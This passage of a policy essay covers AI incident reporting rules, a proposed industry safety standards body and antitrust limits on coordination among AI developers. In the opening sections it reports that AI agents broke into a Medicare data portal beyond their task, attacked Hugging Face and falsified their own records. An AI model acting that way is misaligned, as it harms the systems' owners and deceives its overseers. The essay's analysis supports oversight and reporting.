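SB 53's reporting trigger is much narrower. The Medicare breach injured nobody, and nobody has publicly reported that the agent deceived OpenAI, so the company probably did not have to report the breach in California. It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack. Agents falsified parts of their own records, but OpenAI could argue that this did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

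A reporting deadline also starts only when the company knows about the incident. If the EU's five-day rule had applied to the Medicare breach and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, the first report would have been due by 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI sent its email. But the agent had broken in 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that time. Australia's plan to also require security controls throughout development could do more to prevent late detection.

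The Australian proposals follow a Rapid Review by several government agencies. The review's third recommendation is to consider mandatory reporting, with a deadline, of both misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by AI agents. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations and plans to introduce a bill in 2027. Bot Mutiny, a little-known site that cites the Guardian, reports in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) that the government published the recommendations but not the review's findings. Other developers therefore can't use the findings to check their own systems.

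SB 53, like the EU code, doesn't make developers warn competitors that might have the same problem.

### What a common report would contain

After an incident, companies currently choose what to disclose. According to an expert quoted by The Record, Irregular's published account of its tests omitted dates, the people responsible for each fix and any criteria for checking the improvements. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, maintains a public monitor of AI incidents. But its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an AI-generated summary of a breach that Anthropic had already announced. Such entries make known incidents easier to find but can't replace reports from the companies involved.

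According to The Decoder, METR has suggested that a full investigation should establish, among other things, which models were involved, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects this to take weeks or months but thinks a narrower inquiry could supply the basic facts sooner. With a common report, a company could similarly file a short version first and complete it later.

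The table shows what such a report on the Medicare breach might look like, using public information.

| Field | Known | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models | Its name and version |
| Task and setting | Research on medical spending | Whether this was training or evaluation |
| Time | 19 June, around 4 to 5 a.m. in eastern Australia | When the access ended |
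| System affected | The Medicare statistics portal, after a failed attempt to get data from a health research agency | Whether the agent breached any other system in the same run |
| Harm | The agent retrieved non-public data and created a small test file; OpenAI found no evidence that it accessed patient records | Whether anyone outside OpenAI has confirmed this |
| Detection | A retrospective review of training and evaluation runs, by 12 August | The exact date, and why monitoring missed the breach in June |
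| Notification | Email to a public inbox on 10 September | Why OpenAI waited at least 29 days |
| Cause | The agent exploited a flaw in the portal | Why it went beyond its task |
| Fix | Services Australia began securing the portal in September | What OpenAI changed because of this breach |
| Risk to others | | Whether other developers' agents have attacked the same kind of system |

None of these fields requires a company to explain how the agent got in. The last field would be the most useful to rivals. In the Irregular incidents, other clients would have known to check their own runs from the testing firm's name alone.

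### Why companies stay silent

A developer that discloses a breach may be admitting to a crime or inviting a lawsuit. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face contacted law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he did not believe OpenAI had acted maliciously. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that several Republican state attorneys general nevertheless asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the breach.

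This encourages companies to stay silent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reporting a breach costs a company $10 million in legal trouble and lost business, while being caught hiding it costs $50 million. Staying silent is then cheaper on average if the chance of being caught is below 20 percent. That chance may well be low, since victims often don't notice the intrusion.

A government can make reporting more attractive by reducing its cost or by increasing the penalty for concealment. Australia is considering both. The Rapid Review recommends exploring limits on how authorities can use what a company discloses, and options for a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by AI. If those limits cut the cost of reporting to $4 million, silence would be cheaper only when the chance of being caught was below 8 percent. But if the limits were too broad, a company could escape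 responsibility for careless testing by reporting the result.

Security is a better reason for withholding details than for hiding an incident. Publishing the method before the victim has fixed the flaw could help other attackers. That risk doesn't justify keeping the details from the victim, who needs them to fix the flaw. OpenAI offered Services Australia further evidence in private, and could have done so a month earlier.

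The first company to disclose a breach risks the most harm to its reputation. OpenAI had to announce an alarming new kind of failure, but when Meta disclosed its breach two weeks later, it could describe it as similar to those at other companies. Some disclosures may even help a company's image by making its models look powerful. The security adviser Javvad Malik told Infosecurity Magazine that AI companies seemed to be competing over how powerful their models were.

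Requiring every developer to report breaches would remove much of the disadvantage of reporting first. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. They also acknowledged that, for now, they can decide whether to tell anyone about a breach.

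## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a self-regulatory organisation, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would be funded by the industry, write detailed safety rules for its members and check that they follow them. No organisation in the United States yet does both for all the leading developers. The Frontier Model Forum publishes guidance, but its members are free to ignore it.

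### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published the proposal for the authority in July 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms under government supervision. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, AI companies would fund the body and the US government would back it. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and the open-source community.

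The body would test models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, and for deception and other risks from AI agents. At first, developers would voluntarily submit each model up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The requirement would apply to foreign and open-weight models, but not to start-ups or academic systems.

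Thirty days contain about 21 working days, and the EU code suggests at least 20 for most tests of this kind. A developer would therefore have almost no time to fix a problem before its planned launch. While the scheme remained voluntary, a rival could avoid any delay by not submitting its model.

Hassabis expected companies to take part anyway, because being tested would mark them as frontier developers. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI quickly welcomed the plan, although xAI's Elon Musk called it only "a good starting point for discussions". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with the direction but had argued in June for a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models.

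TechCentral points out that Hassabis didn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. The government could bar an untested model from the US market, but that would not stop people from downloading its weights from abroad.

### What the companies have confirmed

On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times. The story includes no statement from Google or Anthropic. Hassabis's proposal makes Google's interest clear, but the evidence of Anthropic's involvement comes mostly from OpenAI and unnamed sources.

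Most of the other details also come from unnamed sources. The Information covered the early talks in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* and reported the name and timetable on 24 September. Stan (2026) summarised that report and some later ones in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, but noted that her outlet, TNW, had not verified it.

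| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The three companies are working together on a standards body | OpenAI's statement of 15 September |
| Their talks began before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September | Unnamed sources, in The Information |
| They hope to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight | Unnamed sources, in The Information |
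| They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order won too little support inside the Trump administration | The same report, as summarised by Stan |
| The body would set standards for testing, incident reporting and auditors | Later press reports, as summarised by Stan |

None of the three companies appears to have announced a launch by early December. The founders may have changed the plan since September, when even the name was tentative.

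### What the authority would do

Common standards could fix the tasks, tools and budget for each test so that members' scores are comparable, unlike the results of OpenAI's and Anthropic's cross-tests. They could also require members to report incidents to one body, which could then warn the other members.

The authority would also certify outside auditors. Without agreed qualifications for auditors, a developer can hire a firm with little experience with frontier models and still advertise an independent audit.

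These functions could turn a voluntary pledge into one that outsiders can check. Suppose a company has promised to test its models "thoroughly" for hacking ability. A standard could specify the tasks and the minimum number of attempts, and a certified auditor could compare the company's report with its logs. If the model escaped during the test, the incident rules would set a deadline for reporting it. However, the reported functions don't include a common limit on acceptable risk. The earlier standards also leave each company to set its own limit.

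It is unclear whether the authority would test models itself. The body Hassabis proposed would have done so, which is why he thought it needed substantial funding for expert staff and computing power. The later reports mention only standards for testing, which members or their auditors could apply. An authority that ran its own tests would rely less on what members told it, but it would need excellent security because it would have access to several rivals' unreleased models. If developers chose and paid their own auditors instead, an auditor might hesitate to fail a valuable client.

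The founders also haven't explained how the authority would work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government institute that already tests models. Developers could avoid duplicate tests if the authority accepted CAISI's results, but otherwise they might have to satisfy two sets of testers with different methods.

It is also unclear who would have to join. Three companies are planning the authority, while twelve have published safety frameworks. Musk praised Hassabis's proposal, but that didn't commit xAI to joining a body its rivals had designed. Cohere's chief executive has called the leading American companies a "cartel".

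### How FINRA obtains compliance

FINRA has much more power than an ordinary trade association. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the American public to join it. FINRA's staff examine these firms and can demand records and testimony. If they find a violation, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel the firm, and expulsion usually puts the firm out of the brokerage business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties.

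| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The authority as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership or participation | Compulsory by law | Voluntary at first, then a condition of access to the US market | No legal duty to join |
| Examination | Staff can demand records and testimony | The body tests models before release | Not yet explained |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | Not yet explained |
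| Government role | The SEC supervises it | The US government backs it | None |

A voluntary body could copy some of this by contract, with members agreeing to inspections and fines. But a company would have little reason to pay a large fine if leaving the authority would hurt it less.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, a penalty of 2 makes it worthwhile for a developer to adopt a safeguard whatever its rival does. Suppose the developer can avoid the penalty by leaving, and the lost reputation reduces its payoff by only 0.5. Leaving without adopting the safeguard then has an expected payoff of 1.5 + 3*p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival adopts the safeguard, which is always more than the 4*p* from adopting it. Leaving would have to reduce the payoff by more than 1 before a developer with any doubt that its rival will adopt the safeguard would adopt it.

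Customers and insurers could raise that cost by insisting on models from members. A law could raise it much further by requiring developers to be members to do business, as brokers must be.

Having so few members could also make it difficult for the authority to discipline them. FINRA oversees about 3,000 firms, so it can expel a small one with almost no effect on its budget. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paid equal shares of the authority's costs, expelling one would remove a third of its income. A larger membership, an endowment or fees paid several years in advance would make the authority less dependent on any one company.

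Government supervision also gives outsiders some protection if the members write weak rules. The SEC can reject a FINRA rule that serves brokers at the expense of investors. Without a public supervisor, the authority's board would have to provide that protection. Hassabis wanted a majority of independent experts, but it isn't known whether the three companies have kept that part of his proposal. Stan reports that critics, including Bill Gates, have said self-regulation is not enough for AI.

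### Would the standards be open?

The authority has not yet shown that its standards would be open in any of the four senses. Its founders don't appear to have promised that anyone could read the standards for free or use them without paying patent royalties, or to have published any testing software.

It is equally uncertain whether outsiders can help write the standards. The reported working group consists of the three companies, far fewer than Appia's thirteen founders. The seat Hassabis proposed for an open-source representative would help, but it would not replace a public comment period or a vote for every company that has to follow the rules.

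The authority would have good reason to keep its test questions secret, but it could publish the scoring rules, budgets and auditor qualifications. A developer outside the authority could then follow the same methods, although its results would be less convincing unless an independent party had tested its models on the secret questions.

Google and OpenAI could also propose the public parts to Appia, where both are members. That would let companies such as Siemens and Mastercard comment on standards for models they buy.

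### The White House accord

On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, five days after The Information described a body without government oversight. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Their four-point joint commitment focuses on independent audits and "robust internal controls".

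The accord includes Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which are not in the reported working group. Meta's and xAI's signatures are especially notable because Meta refused to sign the EU code and xAI accepted only its safety chapter. But the accord is "morally binding", while the European Commission can fine a company that breaks the AI Act.

The planned authority could make the accord more useful by certifying auditors and having them all check companies against the same specification. Otherwise, two signatories could both claim to have been audited even if only one of their auditors had repeated the company's tests.

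According to Stan, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that he wanted national and international standards. An American authority run by three companies would not provide the oversight that the 21 countries and the EU called for, although its tests could become part of an international standard.

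### Embedded evaluators

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September, while the talks about a standards body were still private. He argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His main reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build more capable AI, and that the agents' attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved group of models could do.

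Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Amodei warned that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

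Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Since mid-October, six METR researchers have had nearly the same access to new Claude models as Anthropic's employees, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

Embedded evaluators could learn much more than the METR and Redwood researchers who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, because they can see decisions as the company makes them and don't have to rely on a selection of old records. They could also help rivals trust each other. If METR had staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies permitted it, METR could tell each company whether the other had kept a promise to delay a model, without revealing how the model worked.

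Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. A bank can't send its supervisors away, but Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary, so its evaluators could feel the same pressure that METR admitted had influenced its report on the Hugging Face attack.

### OpenAI asks for shared thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic both published new proposals on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how much more capable than people AI systems may become, as a starting point for shared standards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. To pass the first, a developer would mainly have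 to show that people can still monitor what its model is doing.

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost". It said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. The same uncertainty keeps a developer from adopting a safeguard in the Stag Hunt.

OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A lower number means better prediction. OpenAI plans to publish its progress on this measure even though the figures are commercially sensitive.

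Rivals could compare these figures only if they agreed to use the same text, which none of the models had seen in training. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which can distort the comparison. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability. If the first divides it into 100 tokens and has a perplexity of 10, the second, dividing it into 125 tokens, has a perplexity of about 6.3. The second looks better although both predicted the passage equally well. A standard could avoid this by measuring prediction per character.

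Even a fair comparison of perplexity would not show whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or conceal its intentions, so OpenAI wants to use other tests as well. Its proposal also doesn't name anyone who would set the thresholds or penalise companies that ignore them.

### Why Amodei wants a law

In an essay published the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for legislation based on five principles. Several news reports, including InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), describe what each principle would require.

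| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments before training and internal use as well as before release | Has started assessing its internal training and use |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with power to block a dangerous model | Requires outside review of some risk reports |
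| Embedded evaluators | Access similar to an employee's | Has given six METR researchers this access |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build better ones | Plans to try a wait of 14 days |
| Pacing | No training or deployment beyond set capability levels without matching safeguards | Has delayed its next model's main training run from November to January |

Amodei compares the waiting period to a "control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor, according to Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. If a company finished a new frontier model every six months, Anthropic's wait would keep its newest model out of AI research for 28 days a year, and the proposed law would keep it out for 120 to 180. The longer wait could be a serious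 disadvantage if rivals did not have to wait.

Amodei still believes that voluntary action can influence competitors. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. Losing good researchers could therefore penalize poor safety work, but his account is anecdotal and his company has an interest in the conclusion. The penalty would be weakest for a company whose recruits care little about safety.

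InfoCom reports that he argues for a law because even one company abandoning its voluntary commitments could endanger the public. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he sees legislation as the only way to make compliance widespread. If eight developers each independently had a 95 percent chance of keeping a promise, the chance that at least one would break it would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 percent.

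Both companies had supported legislation before. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory risk reports and independent evaluation. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argued that democratic governments, rather than private companies acting alone, must ultimately decide the rules. Amodei's November proposal adds embedded evaluators and a waiting period to Anthropic's earlier one.

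Anthropic's reported work on a self-regulatory body doesn't necessarily conflict with this. The authority could develop tests and qualifications for auditors, and Congress could later make them compulsory. Hassabis proposed a similar sequence. The risk is that Congress treats the voluntary body as a reason to do nothing.

Some politicians think Amodei's proposal is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and that their leaders have supported AI legislation. But Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill.

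## Competition law and the objection that incumbents write the rules

Until Congress acts, American developers can slow down together only by agreement, and agreements between rivals are a main target of competition law (antitrust law in the United States). The same law lets outsiders bring a challenge if a few large companies write safety rules that shut them out.

### What antitrust law forbids

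Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements without weighing their effects, because such agreements almost always hurt buyers. These "per se" violations include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or sell less purely to push prices up.

Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then point to a benefit for competition, such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefit.

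Agreements that limit competition are hard to defend on grounds of public safety. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering led to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court ruled that companies cannot defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing makes AI dangerous would be making a similar claim.

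Section 1 applies only if there is an agreement. There is none if Anthropic reads OpenAI's published test results and decides on its own to delay a model, but there is one if the two companies promise each other to delay, even if they never write it down. Public documentation has a legal advantage over private talks because it can raise a developer's confidence in a rival without any promise. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, can also act against a public invitation to collude. It did so in 2006, after Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, used a call with investors to propose an end to a price war.

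### Three imagined agreements

Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make three separate agreements: to publish their test results in the same format, to exchange a confidential list of vulnerabilities, and to release no new models for six months.

| Agreement | Effect on competition | Likely legal risk | What would add to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common report template | Buyers can compare models more easily | Low | Asking for prices or launch dates, or boycotting companies that don't use the template |
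| Shared list of vulnerabilities | Rivals exchange confidential information, but each still decides what to sell | Low to moderate | Including details of unreleased models |
| Joint delay of new models | Buyers get fewer new products | High | Punishing a company that releases a model early |

The list is riskier than the template because rivals can use confidential exchanges to coordinate. But the FTC and the Justice Department said in 2014 that companies could share technical information about cyber threats without much antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the agencies meant attack signatures and defensive measures, not prices, costs, customers or business plans. A jailbreak and its fix would fit that description. But if a company warned rivals that its next model, due in March, was twice as good at finding software flaws, it would also reveal its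 plans. The warnings that would best help rivals prepare are therefore among the hardest to share legally.

The joint delay is riskiest because it directly limits what the companies sell. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, cited near-weekly model releases as a sign of healthy competition. A joint delay would stop those releases. A court might condemn the delay outright, or might judge it by its effects because the situation is so unusual. The engineers' case would be an obstacle either way.

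The Justice Department has also treated a joint delay of technology as an antitrust problem. In 1969 it sued the leading American carmakers for agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced air pollution, and they settled without a trial. The comparison is imperfect, since the carmakers delayed a safeguard, while AI developers would be delaying the technology that creates the danger. But both agreements concern when competitors may introduce a new technology.

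Many real standards would fall between the template and the delay. If a standard requires 20 working days of testing, every model takes longer to reach the market, but each company still decides when to start. The companies could defend this rule as quality control, but an agreement on the launch date would be much harder to defend. A law that imposed a delay would avoid the problem, because companies obeying it would not be making an agreement with each other.

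### When rivals pack the meeting

The best-known case on captured standards concerns electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. Around 1980 the code approved steel conduit but not plastic. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed adding plastic, and one of the association's expert panels agreed.

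Steel companies, led by Allied Tube, then recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic at its annual meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury found that the steel companies had broken none of the association's rules but had still restrained trade. It put Indian Head's loss at $3.8 million, which was tripled under the law.

In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), Allied Tube argued that it had only been trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law permits. The Supreme Court rejected that defence because the vote at issue had taken place in a private body whose members had money at stake. The Court recognised that private standards can greatly benefit competition, but only if members base their decisions on technical merit and the procedures stop interested companies from biasing the result.

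An AI standard could exclude competitors in a similar way. If it required every developer to monitor how people use its model, no open-weight model could pass, because a developer can't monitor copies on other people's computers. The rule might be justified, since outsiders can remove the safeguards from such a model. But if the companies that voted for it all sold closed models, an excluded developer could argue that they had acted like the steel companies.

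### What Congress protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk for companies that cooperate openly. Congress passed it for joint research in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993. Courts must judge a qualifying venture by its effects and cannot condemn it outright. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss, not three times as much.

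A joint project to test models for hacking ability could plausibly qualify. But the Act generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict the partners' other research, so it would not cover an agreement among developers to slow down.

In 2004 Congress extended the protection to standards bodies, both for writing standards and for checking whether companies meet them. A body qualifies only if its procedures are open, balance the interests involved, allow appeals and aim for consensus. The amendment does not cover price fixing, market division or unnecessary exchanges of commercial information. It protects only the body and its full-time staff, so a company that helps write a standard and stands to profit from it can still owe triple damages.

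The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might not qualify, because three rivals drafting rules in private would struggle to show a balance of interests. Even if it qualified, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would remain exposed under competition law.

The authority would also lack FINRA's main legal protection. Courts have accepted that securities law can displace antitrust law where the SEC closely supervises the conduct, but the authority would reportedly have no government supervisor. Expulsion is the penalty that would make members comply, but if customers stopped buying an expelled developer's models, that developer could sue the authority and accuse its rivals of organising a boycott. Written grounds for expulsion, a hearing and an independent appeal would help the authority's defence.

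Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard is normally safe if anyone in the market can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, nobody is obliged to follow it, and outsiders have access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A body that punished members for ignoring its rules would fail the requirement that compliance be voluntary and would have to justify itself in other ways. In 2021, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. It did not object to their agreeing on a common filler neck for the cleaning fluid. A safety standard is therefore much easier to defend if developers remain free to exceed it.

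### Do the companies need an exemption?

Amodei wrote in September that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, saw no need for one and said OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. They were partly talking about different things, since Lehane was defending safety talks, while Amodei also wanted companies to agree on the speed of progress.

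Ferguson responded on 15 September, stressing that this was his personal opinion. He objected to companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, and said the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning seeking protection from new competitors.

Mondaq reports that two former enforcers also thought existing law was enough. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said companies needed no exemption for legitimate safety work because the law does not prohibit it. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, said there was no AI exemption from existing laws. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room to work together than the debate suggests.

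The Justice Department was more welcoming than Ferguson but promised little. On 17 September Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust work, said the administration was considering updating the 2014 guidance to cover AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and said none had asked. Three weeks later, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would go well beyond a waiver for conversations.

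Guidance would protect companies less than an exemption would. In it, the agencies explain when they intend to sue, but states and private plaintiffs can still bring their own cases. A court hearing those cases may find the guidance persuasive. A company can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. This would suit a vulnerability exchange because the companies can set out its rules in advance.

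Congress has granted a narrow antitrust exemption before, in a 2015 law with an expiry date that allowed companies to exchange cyber threat information. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a similar exemption for AI companies that share data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. Their proposal would help with the shared list of vulnerabilities but not with the joint delay. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. That exemption does not appear to have become law.

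The Justice Department's AI guidance of 3 December concerns how prosecutors will judge a company's internal controls. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) mentions no provision in the guidance on cooperation between rivals.

Some cooperation is going ahead without an exemption. Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a binding contract to test each other's commercial models through their APIs. Each would promise not to keep the other's data. Because the models are already on sale, the tests would reveal little about either company's release plans. That makes the contract easier to defend under antitrust law, but the tests would be less useful than testing before release.

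### Would shared rules favour the largest companies?

Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accepts that AI needs guardrails. His objection, as quoted in The Straits Times, is about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". He accused the leading American developers of forming a cartel under the guise of safety. Gomez has an interest of his own. Cohere came last when Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, and a demanding common standard would require it to change a great deal.

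David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (companies shaping regulation to serve themselves), according to an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan. Sacks argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but businesses with many small custom models cannot.

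Suppose compliance costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year and 10 percent for one that takes in $50 million. If both would otherwise keep a fifth of their revenue as profit, the cost halves the small company's profit and cuts the large one's by 0.05 percent. The gap widens if each model needs its own assessment. At $500,000 per model, a large developer with four models pays $2 million, while a small company with 40 custom versions pays $20 million.

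Sacks also expects delays. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan account, reports that in August he called the proposed testing body a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long waits. He has a point about capacity. If developers submit ten models a month and the body can test only four, the queue grows by six a month and reaches 36 after half a year. A large developer can sell its older models while it waits, but a start-up with one product may run out of money.

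Other critics point to the timing. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, found it suspicious that the calls came as cheap Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American companies. She also thinks the companies' safety concerns are genuine. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, agrees that many of these concerns are sincere but opposes letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

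A company can believe in a rule and profit from it, so its motives don't determine whether the rule is good. A more useful test is how much the rule would burden the company that proposed it. A waiting period before new models can help with AI research would mostly burden Anthropic and the few rivals that rely heavily on such help, while a costly certificate for every customised model would mostly burden other companies.

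### Exempting small developers

The most direct reply to the cost objection is to exempt small companies. California's SB 53 does this with a $500 million revenue threshold, so the $50 million company in the example would not have to publish a safety framework. The federal FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would scale audits to a developer's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that companies that only use other developers' AI tools would have the lightest duties under the bill. The bill was still waiting for a committee hearing in September.

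The threshold's level matters a great deal. The Korean OhmyNews opinion article *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports Sacks's claim that Anthropic's lobbyists want federal rules to start at 10²⁵ training operations, the EU's threshold. The article puts today's frontier models at around 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. It offers no independent evidence of what Anthropic has lobbied for. Sacks adds that a start-up customising an open-weight model above the threshold would presumably inherit all the duties.

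A law can avoid that result. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on the original developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than most customisation requires.

Exemptions also create a safety risk, because a small company can release a dangerous model. A revenue threshold would leave that model exempt. A threshold based on tested capabilities could cover it, but the company would first have to pay for the tests. Free software such as Inspect lowers that cost, and a government institute could run the most specialised tests with public money.

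### Free texts and outside votes

Small companies also need to be able to read the rules and influence them. The bodies behind the main standards differ widely on this.

| Body or document | Relief for small developers | Free to read? | Can outsiders vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Voluntary, and each organisation chooses the outcomes that suit it | Yes | No, but they can comment |
| ISO/IEC standards | Voluntary, with no exemption by size | No | Yes, through national bodies |
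| Frontier Model Forum | Its guidance is voluntary | Yes, except for the confidential exchange | No |
| EU code of practice | The Act's severe-risk duties start at a high computing threshold | Yes | No, but nearly 1,000 participants contributed |
| Appia Foundation | Companies meet only the criteria for their own part of a system | Planned | Only by joining; an advisory board is planned |
| Shanghai framework | Voluntary | Yes | No, but its authors have consulted outsiders |
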